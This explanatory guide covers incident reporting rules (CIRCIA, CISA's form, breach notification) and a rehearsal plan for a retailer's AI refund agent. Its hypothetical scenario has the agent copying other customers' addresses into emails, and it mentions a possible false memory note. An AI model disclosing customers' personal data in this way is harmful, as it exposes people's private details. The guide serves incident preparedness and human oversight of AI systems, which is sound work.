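In the United States, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CIRCIA, a 2022 law, will extend this duty to many critical infrastructure companies, which will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects it to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors. State laws on personal data breaches already apply to many other companies.

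CIRCIA covers incidents that endanger systems or information "without lawful authority". NIST's definition of an incident contains the same phrase, so both may miss harm that an agent does with permissions it was given. Anthropic and Microsoft raised this objection to NIST's definition, according to the Technology Policy Institute. CISA's new reporting form, announced on 9 November, has a similar limitation. Operators use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and a refund agent that misreads a policy fits none of these well. Operators should therefore explain the agent's role in their own words.

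### Telling customers

*DHS finalizing best practices for notifying victims of major cyber breaches* (Federal News Radio, 2017) summarises draft advice approved that year by an advisory committee of the US Department of Homeland Security. When several organisations are involved, the committee says, the notice should come from the one that recipients know best. For the refund agent, that is the retailer, even if the model or an outside tool caused the fault. The committee also recommends plain language, a signature from someone senior, and a template prepared in advance.

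The committee wanted a balance between speed and accuracy. A notice that goes to everyone may frighten people who lost nothing, but waiting for perfect knowledge can cause more harm. The retailer can resolve much of this by notifying in two steps. It first writes to the customers its logs identify, says what it doesn't know yet, and gives a date for the next message:

> On 12 December, our automated refund system sent your name and home address to another customer. We have stopped the system and asked that customer to delete the email. We are still checking whether it sent anything else, and will write to you again by 16 December.

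The US Federal Trade Commission found that people tend to ignore repeated notices. After the refund agent's incident, one customer might have a changed record, a wrong refund and a disclosed address. Staff should combine the three lists before writing, so that this customer gets one letter about all three problems.

### A rehearsal for the refund agent

Even a plan that looks complete can fail if nobody knows who may pause the agent at night. Readiness surveys can't reveal this because they record what managers believe about their plans, and security vendors often publish them to promote their products. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends exercises before which participants agree on what counts as success. Otherwise, one team may count an alert as a success while another expects the threat to be contained.

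In this rehearsal, an outside address checker has begun returning other customers' details, and the agent copies them into its emails. Only the organiser knows this. The agent writes its first wrong email at 02:00 on a Saturday, then two more every minute. The starting alarm comes at 02:08, when the monitor finds a decoy customer's address in an email still waiting in the queue.

The organiser then withholds information that staff would probably lack in a real incident:

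- Nobody can tell whether the cause is an attack, a false memory note or a faulty service.
- The email provider's log arrives 40 minutes late, so staff can't count the messages that have left.
- The model developer will release records only to the retailer's named contact, who is on holiday.
- The manager who normally approves a shutdown doesn't answer the telephone.

Staff should be able to stop the agent without any of these answers. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during the investigation and who decides.

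The time allowed for stopping the emails follows from the retailer's target of no more than ten wrong emails. Each email waits ten minutes before it leaves, so staff have to freeze the queue within:

*10 + 10 ÷ 2 = 15 minutes of the first wrong email*

The alarm has used eight of these minutes, which leaves seven. The other pass marks in the table are the retailer's own choices:

| Decision or task | Clock starts | Pass mark |
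|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent and freeze the email queue | At the alarm | 7 minutes |
| Ask the developer and the address checker to preserve their records | When the agent stops | 30 minutes |
| List every customer whose data left, and who received it | When the email log arrives | 2 hours, with nobody missing |
| Decide which legal deadlines apply and when they began | When the agent stops | 4 hours |
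| Approve the first notice to customers | When the list is complete | 2 hours |

Staff should practise the pause and the search on a copy of the retailer's systems and time both with a stopwatch. The organiser can hide ten disclosed addresses in the test logs. Staff pass only if they find all ten, because a customer whose address they missed would not be notified. They can talk through the remaining decisions around a table while the organiser moves the scenario's clock forward.

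Japan AISI's response guide judges AI systems by observability and controllability, meaning whether staff can see what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. The search for the ten addresses tests observability. The test of controllability should include whether staff can avoid stopping too much, since the guide warns against suspending whole systems unnecessarily. The retailer fails this part if its clerks can't issue refunds while the agent is paused. The organiser can assign roles using the sample division in the Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework. At least one rehearsal should make the incident commander unavailable, to check that someone else has the authority to act.

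The retailer should also test its contracts. It can ask its model developer for the records of one harmless test ticket and time the reply. It should then give those records to an employee who took no part in the exercise and ask what the agent did and why. If the employee can't tell, the records wouldn't help in an incident, however quickly they arrived.

Every missed pass mark should lead to a specific correction assigned to a named person. If pausing the agent took 12 minutes because the employee on call was looking for a password, the retailer has to fix that access and repeat the step. Under the same conditions, the agent would have sent 20 wrong emails in those 12 minutes.
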